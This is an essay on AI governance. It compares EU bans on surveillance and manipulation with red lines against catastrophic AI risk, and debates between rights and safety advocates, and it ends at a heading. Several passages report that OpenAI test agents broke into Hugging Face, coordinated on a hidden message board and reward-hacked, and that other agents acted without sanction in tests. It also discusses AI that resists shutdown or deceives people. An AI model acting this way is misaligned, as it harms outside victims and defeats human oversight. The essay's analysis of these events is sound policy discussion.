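# Bans on AI surveillance and manipulation, and red lines against catastrophic AI risk: do the two agendas help or hinder each other?

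## Two kinds of AI prohibition and the people who want them

Campaigners and governments have proposed two broad kinds of prohibition on artificial intelligence (AI). The first bans uses of AI such as mass surveillance, manipulation, and social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or character and treating them worse for a low score). The second, red lines against catastrophic risk, is meant to prevent mass casualties or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. The European Union has put some bans of the first kind into law, while the catastrophic-risk red lines exist mainly as voluntary commitments and campaign demands.

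People who agree that AI needs rules disagree about how these two agendas affect each other. Winning the bans might make the red lines easier to get, but it might also use up attention, money and diplomatic capacity that the red lines need. A push for red lines might likewise take those resources from the bans.

News coverage tends to blur the difference between the two kinds of prohibition. US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and almost 150 became law (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). The bills dealt with subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision-making systems and rogue AI, but the media called them all "AI legislation".

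### Use, capability and development

Legislators can try to prevent a harm from AI at different stages, and the stage they choose determines who can break the rule and who could catch violators.

A *use ban* prohibits something that a person or organisation does with AI, whatever the system is capable of. The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains one on live facial recognition by police in public places. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a police force that puts mobile cameras with facial recognition in a shopping mall to look for wanted people. The police force commits the breach, and the firm that sold the cameras does not, because this clause covers only use. Outsiders can see the breach only once the cameras are up, and a national authority has to go and check.

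A *capability ban* prohibits building or releasing a system that can do a specified dangerous thing, or is disposed to do it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of a rule that AI systems must refuse all requests for help with biological weapons, even when a user tries to get round the refusal. The developer is the one who breaks such a rule. Tests can reveal the breach before the system is released and anyone is harmed, and a regulator checks compliance by examining the developer's evidence. The essay puts the burden of proof on the developer and compares this to nuclear power, where an operator must demonstrate a very low probability of failure before the plant runs.

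A model that has learned the relevant biology but reliably refuses to share it is "able" but not "disposed." Only a ban on the ability would prohibit that model.

A *ban on development* prohibits the work itself, typically the training of models beyond some level. The best-known example was proposed but never became law. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. A lab would break such a ban during training, before anyone knew what the new model could do. Inspectors would therefore need to know what was running in data centres, for whom and for how long. "More powerful than GPT-4" is hard to check in advance, so a workable ban needs a measurable threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power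 Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes one candidate, from California's SB 53. This 2025 law treats a model as frontier AI, meaning among the most capable of its time, if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The law attaches duties to such models but does not ban them.

A capability ban can be closer to a ban on development than the definitions suggest. According to the OECD-site essay, today's developers probably could not prove that a large language model will not cross a given red line, because the inner workings of these models are opaque, they learn by imitating human text, and people keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The essay accepts that developers who cannot prove this would have to rethink how they build AI. A capability ban with a strict burden of proof would then keep most current models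 off the market, much as a ban on development would.

Prohibitions on the same subject can also take different forms. The essay includes both a ban on using AI for mass surveillance in public spaces and a rule that an AI agent must never track the neighbours' movements, even if its user asks. Conversely, one EU member state suggested adding to the AI Act's prohibitions any AI system intended to develop or distribute malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) records the Commission's reply that other EU law seemed to cover the risk, but that it would keep monitoring the matter.

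### What the EU already prohibits

Article 5 of the AI Act is the main body of use bans in force anywhere. It began to apply on 2 February 2025 with eight prohibitions. In plain words, nobody in the EU may sell, put into service or use AI to:

- manipulate or deceive people so that their behaviour changes materially and they suffer, or are reasonably likely to suffer, significant harm;
- do similar harm by exploiting the vulnerabilities of groups such as children, disabled people or people in precarious social or economic circumstances;
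- score people over time on their behaviour or personality and then treat them badly in an unrelated part of life, or out of proportion to what they did;
- predict that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits;
- build facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV;
- infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons;
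- sort individuals by biometric data to deduce their ethnicity, politics, union membership, religion or sexual orientation;
- identify people live and at a distance in public places for law enforcement, outside narrowly defined exceptions (only the use is unlawful here, not the sale).

A clause bans a system only if the system meets every condition in it. The Bundesnetzagentur explains that the crime-prediction clause does not cover software that predicts crime by location, or tools that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts. A call centre violates the emotion clause if it uses software to detect anger from its employees' voices and webcam images. In most other settings the same software counts as "high-risk", which means it is lawful under certain conditions.

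The list had little enforcement behind it for its first year and a half. According to the Commission's May 2026 report, the rules on enforcing Article 5 would apply only from 2 August 2026, and member states were still designating the responsible authorities. Member states told the Commission that they had too little practical experience to judge how well the prohibitions work. Article 5 therefore shows that use bans can be passed into law, but there is barely any evidence yet on compliance.

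In July 2026 the EU added prohibitions on AI that generates realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. They take effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026). Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), users breach the prohibitions only by using a system to generate such material. Providers breach them by releasing a system meant to generate it, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and for which such output is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome. The regulation's preamble says that the prohibition should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. The rule therefore bans release without safeguards but not the ability itself, which places it, unusually, somewhere between a use ban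 and a capability ban. Of everything in Article 5, it is closest in form to a rule that models must refuse to help with bioweapons.

Elsewhere, governments have mostly prohibited particular uses of AI. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier AI, including the EU. Prohibitions there address what an actor does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, and only 22 percent of all provisions in the dataset are in binding law. Schwab and colleagues write that, as a result, "enforcement waits on harm". That is a little too strong for Article 5, because seven of its eight original clauses also cover putting a system on the market, so a seller can be in breach before anyone has used the product.

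### The usual catastrophic-risk red lines

Four dangers recur in proposals for catastrophic-risk red lines.

*Loss of control* covers systems that resist correction or shutdown, or that act against people's wishes in ways people cannot undo. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. Misbehaviour in a test is far from permanent loss of control, but there is now some evidence for this item on the list beyond thought experiments.

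*Self-replication* means an AI system copying or improving itself without human approval. *Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons* usually comes with a qualifier such as "meaningful uplift", which means a real difference to what the person could otherwise do. *Offensive cyber capability* is the ability to attack computer systems.

These four differ in how easily anyone could test for them. The OECD-site essay treats self-replication as fairly tractable, since it involves identifiable actions and outcomes, and uses "power-seeking" as its hard case. It tentatively defines power-seeking as an action that leaves the system with a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future. Read literally, that might cover an agent that installs a useful program. "Meaningful uplift" has a similar problem, because somebody has to decide how much help is meaningful. *Open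 Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the technical side of AI risk, finds that current threshold definitions are largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Article 5 also has vague terms, such as "significant harm", but a court can interpret them after the event, in a case with a victim and a defendant, whereas a red line that has to work before release can't rely on that.

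### How both sides came to say "red lines"

The phrase "red lines" first became prominent in European AI policy as a demand about surveillance. On 12 January 2021, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, and 61 other organisations wrote to the European Commission, which was then drafting the AI Act, to ask for "clear regulatory red lines" against uses of AI that violate fundamental rights (EDRi, *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines*, 2021). EPIC, a US privacy organisation that signed the letter, lists the targets in *Civil Society Groups Urge EU to Prohibit Certain Red-Line Uses of AI* (2021): biometric mass surveillance, AI at borders, social scoring, and predictive policing and other tools that assess criminal risk.

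The Commission published its proposal in April 2021, and in November 114 organisations asked for a much longer list of bans. *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021) called for a ban on remote biometric identification by anyone, police or private, on live or recorded footage. It also called for a general ban on emotion recognition, which the final Act prohibits only in workplaces and schools. The groups did succeed in extending the social scoring ban to private bodies. They saw a red line as a limit on the conduct of states and companies, including sellers, and the statement also called for a ban on selling biometric identification systems where prohibited use was reasonably foreseeable.

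Catastrophic-risk advocates' use of the phrase "red lines" has a different origin. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* traces it to the law on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which treats some risks as requiring prohibition and others as requiring management. The essay on the OECD's site mentions that leading AI scientists called for red lines at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of expert meetings. At the Seoul AI Safety Summit in 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a statement on severe risks, and 16 AI developers signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Both documents dealt with thresholds of intolerable risk.

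"Red lines" was already ordinary diplomatic language, so neither group needed to borrow the phrase from the other. By September 2024 their uses of it overlapped. In *The AI Red Line Challenge*, Randolph and Rotenberg (2024) of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a network of policy experts and human rights advocates, write that red lines determine which AI systems "should not be developed or deployed". A year later the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a petition to governments, used the phrase for both kinds of demand. Someone asking for AI red lines may now mean a rule for police cameras or a rule for a laboratory in California.

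### The two camps

Rights advocates, whom others often call the AI ethics camp, prioritize present harms to people's rights. Catastrophic-risk advocates, usually called the AI safety camp, prioritize preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. Even insiders confuse the labels. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls a November 2022 talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just started a year of safety work at OpenAI. Aaronson said that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were near-synonyms, and that he had since learned the two communities despised each other.

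The quarrel was already some years old when the pause letter of March 2023 brought it to a large audience. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) recount in *Views on AI aren't binary* that over 30,000 people signed the letter and that it drew sharp criticism from another group of researchers who work on AI's risks to society. The critics objected that the letter gave disproportionate attention to speculative dangers and passed over harms that the AI industry was already causing.

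The two sides disagree partly about facts. Bristow and colleagues think that one source of the disagreement is how likely each side considers AI that nobody can control. Catastrophic-risk advocates generally expect it eventually if the technology keeps developing, while many rights advocates consider the probability negligible for the foreseeable future. The two sides also differ in their values. Safety research tends towards a utilitarian concern for the greatest number, including future generations, while ethics research attends first to people who already carry the heaviest burdens.

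The camps also place the danger at different points in an AI system's life, which partly explains the prohibitions each prefers. The 114 organisations argued in 2021 that the level of risk depends on the context of deployment and that nobody can fully determine it in advance, so the rules must reach the people who deploy AI. Schwab and colleagues, by contrast, observe that training fixes the capabilities of general-purpose models (the EU's term for models that can do many different tasks), that every system built on such a model inherits them, and that no single application reveals them. Both observations seem right about their own cases. Face-matching software is harmless or oppressive depending on who uses it on whom, whereas a model that can guide a novice towards a weapon carries that ability into every product that contains it.

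Plenty of people belong to both camps or fit neither. Häggström says he has tried to work in both fields for over a decade, though he cares more about safety. Bristow and colleagues list much common ground between the camps, including a belief that technology companies usually do not take responsibility seriously, support for many of the same policies, and a worry that design flaws will become harder to reverse over time. They also list disagreements that don't follow camp lines, such as whether openly released models will pose a significant risk and whether the concentration of power in AI companies is antidemocratic. The two labels are still useful for describing who asks for which prohibition first, but they are a poor guide to what any one person believes.

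### Four places where the agendas could meet

Häggström sets out two models of how neighbouring causes interact. In one, the attention and resources for thinking about AI's consequences are fixed, so whatever one cause gains the other loses. In the other, interest in one cause raises awareness of the whole subject, so some of the gain spills over and both may benefit. He says that which model holds is an empirical question. There is no reason to expect a single answer, because the two agendas meet in at least four places.

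- **Public attention.** News space on a given day is limited, but a frightening story about AI can also bring in readers who had ignored the subject.
- **Money and access.** A foundation with a set budget has to choose, and so does an official with one free hour. Over several years new donors can appear and governments can hire more officials, so the limit is firmer in the short run.
- **Legislative bargaining.** Negotiators trade clauses against each other. Only a legislative amendment can change Article 5, so every new prohibition there needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, and a government may give way on one point to win another. The AI Act's final negotiations in 2023 covered both biometric bans and rules for general-purpose models, which made such trades possible.
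- **International negotiation.** A treaty needs the consent of states that may themselves do what others want to prohibit. A government that watches its own cities with facial recognition could sign a red line on bioweapons help and walk away from a text that covered both.

A joint campaign might therefore raise public concern about both surveillance and catastrophe and still produce a draft treaty that important states refuse to sign. Evidence that the two causes help each other in news coverage would not show whether they also do so in treaty negotiations.

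## The case that the two agendas strengthen each other

Researchers first argued for cooperation between the two camps several years before the pause letter. They were writing about AI research and policy in general, and called the two sets of concerns "near-term" and "long-term". Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, proposed dividing people instead into those who develop AI for intellectual reasons and "societalists", who care about its effects on society. This would put rights advocates and catastrophic-risk advocates on the same side. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected that the labels are ambiguous and describe people's real differences badly.

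Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the divide between near- and long-term concerns a mistake. They argued that people worried about advanced AI have a reason to care about the policies and collaborations being set up now, because these could significantly affect long-term outcomes. People who work on privacy or bias could also use the other group's forecasting.

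That is a reason to talk, but it doesn't show that a ban on facial recognition would help establish a red line on bioweapons. Supporters rely on four more specific claims, any of which could be true while the others are false: that enacted bans prove prohibition is possible, that a broader coalition has more votes, that both agendas resist unaccountable power, and that both need the same means of enforcement.

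### Enacted bans show that prohibition is possible

An enacted ban partly answers anyone who argues that AI is too general a technology for a workable prohibition. Randolph and Rotenberg call fundamental rights "a good starting point for AI prohibitions", and cite the EU's bans and UNESCO's non-binding Recommendation on AI ethics, which rejects the use of AI for mass surveillance and social scoring. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks that new red lines "build upon and enforce existing global frameworks". Euronews (2025) reported that its signatories welcomed the EU's legislation but warned that a patchwork of national and EU rules would not be enough for a technology that crosses borders.

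The signatories' own examples of successful red lines were treaties on subjects such as biological weapons, human cloning and the high seas. If those treaties already show that states can agree on prohibitions, Article 5 adds less evidence than it seems to. It could still show that legislators can define a forbidden AI practice precisely enough to enforce the ban, but there is little proof of that so far because enforcement has barely begun. Even a well-enforced ban on police cameras would not show how to define "meaningful uplift".

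The claim would be stronger if the drafters of a capability ban borrowed from Article 5, or if a government said that the EU's experience had persuaded it to support one. It would be weaker if governments with use bans rejected capability bans as often as other governments did.

### A broader coalition has more votes

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, make the fullest argument for a "united front", though they state as an assumption that it would have more influence. They worry that public quarrels will "poison the well". Policymakers might come to see the experts as a set of interest groups instead of an "epistemic community", a network of specialists with a coherent agenda.

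Stix and Maas offer three historical cases. Nanotechnology researchers split publicly in the early 2000s, most notably in the 2003 debate between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, and the field missed a chance to involve politicians in its responsible development. Biologists did better with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different sources. At the 1975 Asilomar conference they agreed on safety standards, and their openness encouraged an informed public debate. In the 1950s and 1960s, natural and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems agreed on concrete policy goals and built links with officials and with Soviet scientists. Stix and Maas credit these opponents with setting the stage for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

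The two successes involved people who already agreed on what they wanted. Rights advocates and catastrophic-risk advocates want different prohibitions, so an alliance between them would be more like trading votes. That helps only if each side brings supporters the other lacks and keeps the ones it already had. A bill that covers both subjects can lose votes, and a treaty can lose signatories in the same way.

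Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, suggest that the two sides "might even agree to strategically align" to pass regulation covering both sets of risks while a political window is open. However, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of over 6,000 papers, found strong clustering by field and only fragile connections between safety and ethics research.

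The two camps have formed joint campaigns, whose record can help test whether the agendas strengthen each other. The best evidence that they do would be a law that passed with both camps' support after each camp had failed alone. If supporters left a campaign because it had added the other camp's demand, that would be evidence against the claim.

### Both resist unaccountable power

Rights advocates object to police forces and platforms that watch or steer people without answering to them, while catastrophic-risk advocates fear an AI system that nobody can correct or remove. Stix and Maas think both camps could support protecting citizens from "unaccountable perception control", meaning opaque techniques that let authorities shape people's behaviour and values. Rights advocates would support this protection because of today's commercial surveillance, and catastrophic-risk advocates would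 support it to prevent lock-in, in which a state of affairs such as an AI-enabled dictatorship becomes practically impossible to reverse.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a closer connection between the two agendas. An existential risk threatens human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Discussions of AI usually assume a *decisive* version, caused by one abrupt event. In the standard example, a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Kasirzadeh adds an *accumulative* version, in which smaller disruptions build up and reinforce each other, societies lose their resilience, and a triggering event then causes a collapse from which they cannot recover.

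She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals exploit insecure household devices, people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hinders attempts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments are too busy at home to coordinate.

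If catastrophe can come about this way, bans on manipulation and mass surveillance themselves reduce existential risk, because they help societies stay able to absorb a shock. The scenario's trigger is also the kind of attack that a red line on offensive cyber capability is meant to prevent, so the scenario gives a reason for both kinds of prohibition. However, it is a thought experiment, with no probability attached to any step.

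Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. She argues that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19's growth from a regional outbreak into a global emergency. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but it is weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since economies and supply chains largely recovered. She also responds to the complaint that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She agrees that the complexity is real and argues that it calls for better monitoring and computer simulations.

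Some rights advocates make a similar argument. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the rights group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) describe a chain of events in which human rights violations erode democracy, societies fail to coordinate, and they become unable to deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's), and they accept that the neglect of such chains needs empirical study.

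Both agendas oppose unaccountable power, but they could come into conflict if a remedy for catastrophic risk creates more of it. Kasirzadeh thinks that decisive risks call for centralized control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, including international monitoring of advanced AI development. Rights advocates could reasonably ask who would hold the monitors to account. If catastrophic-risk advocates won the monitors inspection powers that rights groups then had to fight, the claim that the agendas strengthen each other would look false. The claim would gain support if governments handled AI emergencies worse after AI surveillance or manipulation had weakened their countries' courts, elections or press.

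### Both agendas need the same machinery

Enforcing any ban on AI systems requires someone to detect breaches, collect incident reports and order systems off the market. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), calls for governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Registration should give them a view of the most advanced AI within their borders and "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". An authority looking for unlawful emotion-detection software also needs to know what is on the market and have the power to remove it.

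People working on red lines already treat some of this as a joint task. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes closed-door sessions at the 2025 Athens Roundtable, a policy conference, where participants worked on measurable red-line thresholds and the institutions needed to prevent and respond to AI incidents.

Kasirzadeh argues that accumulative and decisive risks need different kinds of oversight, which may make it harder for the two agendas to share institutions. In her view, accumulative risks need many bodies that each watch one sector and share data, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. Decisive risks need central oversight and quick emergency response. She proposes a tiered system that combines both. The two agendas may therefore share legal powers and a format for incident reports but need different inspectors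 with different skills.

Budgets would show whether this claim holds. A country that already enforces use bans should be able to add a red line cheaply, with the same incident database and the same power to withdraw AI systems, rather than needing a new agency and new specialists.

### An audit duty that each camp could support

Stix and Maas propose that the camps cooperate through *incompletely theorized agreements*, a term from constitutional law for agreements in which people settle on a policy without settling on the reasons for it. Such agreements suit cases where the underlying disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. Stix and Maas mention the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement that such agreement made possible.

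Sætra and Danaher name algorithm audits as a possible area of overlap. Suppose a legislature is considering a rule that would require developers of general-purpose models to let an independent auditor test each model before release and every year afterwards, and would allow a regulator to withdraw any model that fails.

A rights advocate can support a rule requiring outside testing of AI models because testers would look for discriminatory errors, leaks of personal data and manipulative behaviour, and their findings would give affected people evidence for a complaint. A catastrophic-risk advocate can support it because testers would check, before release, whether the model helps with biological weapons or resists shutdown. Developers racing competitors have a motive not to look too hard for these problems themselves. Neither advocate has to convince the other about the odds of uncontrollable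 AI. Stix and Maas add that such policies can last longer because they don't assume that AI will advance and don't become obsolete if it does.

Rights advocates and catastrophic-risk advocates start to disagree when the legislature has to say what the auditor must test. Suppose there is money for a hundred days of testing per model. The rights advocate wants most of them spent after release, visiting the employers and agencies that use the model to check how it treats different groups in hiring or welfare decisions. The catastrophic-risk advocate wants specialists in biology and computer security to spend the hundred days before release, trying to get the model to reveal dangerous abilities.

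They will probably disagree on other details too:

- **Coverage.** A threshold based on computing power catches frontier AI and misses a small firm's face-matching software.
- **Publication.** Rights advocates want the results in public, while a report on how a model helped with a pathogen may be too dangerous to print.
- **Failure.** A regulator might give a developer six months to correct a biased model but would have to keep a model with a serious weapons capability off the market altogether.

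A rule that auditors "shall assess risks to society", with the details left to the regulator, is the kind of vague agreement that Stix and Maas warn against. They count a certification scheme with named safety tests as a real policy, but a statement that developers should "ensure responsible AI development" as only the appearance of one. In their view, if the camps agreed on vague principles, they would stop debating their differences without getting a workable policy.

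A more honest version of the law would have two lists of tests, one for models that help make decisions about people and one for models above a computing threshold. The two camps would share little beyond the duty to admit auditors and the power of withdrawal. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguish four ways of dealing with the divide: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalized coexistence and critical bridging. They favour the last, in which both sides work on shared research problems. A law with two separate lists looks more like compartmentalized coexistence.

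### Agreement on machinery, disagreement about what to forbid

Critics of bridging can say that the audit law merely postpones the argument, because someone still has to decide which audit results should keep a system off the market. Loi and colleagues think one side would win that argument every time. They accept that near-term accountability work and long-term safety research could in theory inform each other, but they argue that this "breaks down" where people follow longtermism, because "one framework is designed to override the other". They describe longtermism as the idea that far-future effects should dominate today's decisions.

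If the sum includes a trillion possible future people, a policy that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth a million lives. Hardly any present injustice could weigh as much, so a regulator who reasoned this way would always spend the auditor's next day on catastrophic-risk tests. Loi and colleagues add that rights do not belong in such a sum, because benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights.

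Sætra and Danaher cite the linguist Emily Bender's view that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms, and note that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres link longtermism to eugenics. Sætra and Danaher doubt that such critics would agree on a shared chart of risks.

The override objection applies to a particular moral theory, and much of the case for guarding against catastrophic risk doesn't depend on that theory. Häggström proposed in 2024 to drop the word "long-term" because, he noted, estimates of the time until critical advances in AI had often shrunk from decades to single-digit years. On that timescale, most of the people at risk are already alive, so anyone who cares about them has a reason to want the tests. Loi and colleagues separate the reasonable claim that future people matter from the calculations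 they reject. Legislators can also limit the danger of override by writing both lists of tests, and the money for each, into the law, so that no regulator can quietly move the whole budget to one list.

Sætra and Danaher borrow a different answer from corporate risk management, where an organisation is expected to address different kinds of risk at the same time, each in proportion. A chemical company, for example, plans both for spills this year and for long-term threats to its business model. It can tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or end the activity that causes it. Someone sceptical of extinction scenarios could therefore acknowledge the risk and argue for tolerating it for now. The comparison is limited because the two camps have no equivalent of the executives who can settle such questions in a company.

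These replies make a shared audit law look feasible. They do much less to show that the two camps could agree on prohibitions, because the camps still want different things forbidden and have to bargain over them. A government could also use the audits as an excuse for enacting neither kind of ban. Stix and Maas acknowledge a related danger, that a hasty agreement on one policy could end discussions early that would have led both camps to prefer another.

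## Why some rights advocates object to catastrophic-risk priorities

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 cited research by people who became some of the letter's sharpest critics. It cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major and the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Three days after the letter appeared, the four replied in a statement on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded (DAIR, 2023).

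The four critics accepted some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media. But they said it ignored the exploitation of workers, mass data theft and the concentration of power in a few hands. The letter, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), asked labs to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. The critics wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model architectures and answer for what their products generate. These laws would also cover models already on sale, while the letter's main remedy was for models that did not exist yet.

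In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." One of those supporters was Elon Musk, who signed the letter and whose foundation gave the institute more than €3.5 million in 2021, making it the largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

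The critics were making several objections at once. Some of them fail if an AI catastrophe is likely, and others would hold even then.

### Hypothetical harms displace documented ones

*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024), a paper in a medical-ethics journal, argues that existential risk gets more weight than it deserves because it makes headlines, and that it draws attention away from harms researchers have already documented. The paper cites a preliminary study in which GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. It also cites a 2023 *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists, most of whom worried about near-term problems such as entrenched bias and easier fraud. That poll was about AI in scientific work, so it is weak evidence of how scientists would rank the risk of extinction.

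*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives a fuller version of the argument. It says that governments pass a limited number of laws each year and that people take cues from one another about what to worry about, so a dramatic danger can occupy everyone at once. Society spends little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is improbable, and the paper argues that rogue superintelligence deserves similar treatment. It compares the case for making this risk a global priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Once someone treats an outcome as infinitely bad, any probability above zero is enough to justify prioritizing it.

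They call the outcome improbable because AI depends on people. One species eliminates another by competing for its resources, hunting it or altering its environment, and AI does none of these on its own, since people supply its electricity, chips and cables. A superintelligent system would presumably recognise this dependence and preserve its suppliers, unless someone had first automated the whole economy from mining to chip-making. Each step towards that automation would be a "checkpoint" at which people could see the danger and intervene.

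In response to the dependence argument, Häggström argues that a rogue system without robots could deceive or persuade people into acting for it. It would also have a reason to hide its aims until nobody could stop it. Richards and colleagues anticipated the point about manipulation and propose fighting today's AI-assisted scams. That would be worth doing anyway, but nobody knows whether defences against these scams would work against a far more capable system.

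The comparison with Pascal's wager defeats only arguments that rely on infinite stakes, and catastrophic-risk advocates don't need those. A one percent chance of extinction this century would mean 80 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive. So the dispute is over whether the probability is tiny or merely small, and there are no past cases from which to calculate it. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls AI lab employees' percentages guesswork.

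This objection depends more than the others on catastrophe being unlikely. If catastrophe were likely, it would make sense to move some attention towards it. The objection also assumes that the total amount of attention is fixed, which some preliminary studies have put in doubt. Richards and colleagues go further, claiming that prioritising existential risk may impair work on known harms but that "the converse is not true". This is hard to reconcile with their own premise that attention is finite, because work on known harms would then also take attention away from existential risk, unless that work happens to cover catastrophic harms too.

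Their checkpoints also support the case for red lines more than they seem to intend. A checkpoint protects people only if somebody has the authority to stop the work when developers reach it, and a red line is a way to settle that in advance.

### The 2026 incidents and the word "speculative"

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (Olson, 2026) reports that more than 1,200 agents were involved and roughly 700 took part in the hack. The agents had been collaborating on a hidden message board. OpenAI's investigation attributed their behaviour to unauthorised communication, extreme persistence on difficult tasks, and "reward hacking" (getting a high score in ways the designers did not intend). The UK AI Security Institute's tests have also found cases like this.

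The terms critics used in 2023 no longer fit these events. An AI system acting outside its permissions against an outside organisation is now a documented harm with an identifiable victim, which meets the standard rights advocates set. The victim was Mitchell's employer at the time of the pause letter. Human extinction remains speculative, and the incidents provide no estimate of its probability.

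They do support part of the critics' case. Richards and colleagues expected deadly accidents to come more often from flawed systems than from superintelligent ones. Shah (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*, reported that analysts blamed OpenAI for not fully isolating its test environment. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI failed to restrict the agents properly, and that commentators who panicked were repeating the industry's story about how powerful its products are.

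But it now seems less likely that people will notice the danger in time and step in. Olson writes that OpenAI had spotted warning signs months earlier and did not act on them. Poor isolation explains how the agents got out, but knowing that doesn't make another escape less likely at a company that ignores its own warnings.

### Responsibility moves from the company to the machine

Bender, Gebru and their co-authors wrote in the DAIR statement that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". Gebru told Fortune (2023) that talk of models thinking for themselves "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool".

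The Hugging Face attack made this a practical legal question. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour rather than management's decisions could build the company's defence for it. Olson makes a similar complaint about the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who described the agents as a "civilization" whose members felt frustration and sacrificed themselves. She thinks his story distracts from the failures of the people at OpenAI.

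This objection holds even if catastrophe is likely. If AI systems could kill millions of people, it would be even more important that their makers could not excuse themselves by blaming the machine.

Catastrophic-risk advocates can accept nearly all of this. Häggström quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who accused the leading AI companies in 2022 of not knowing "how to control their AIs". A company can be responsible for an AI that acts on its own, just as the owner of a dangerous dog is usually liable when it bites. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, held OpenAI responsible even while describing its AI as "rogue". Shah reports that he used the phrase "rogue agent" while demanding complete records from the company and $100 million in computing resources for cyber defence.

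Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth with approval. Seth accepts that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things" and wants much better testing and isolation, but he objects to the humanlike language. His position suggests that the two camps could agree on what happened and who should pay for it but still disagree about how to describe the agents.

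### Fear as advertising

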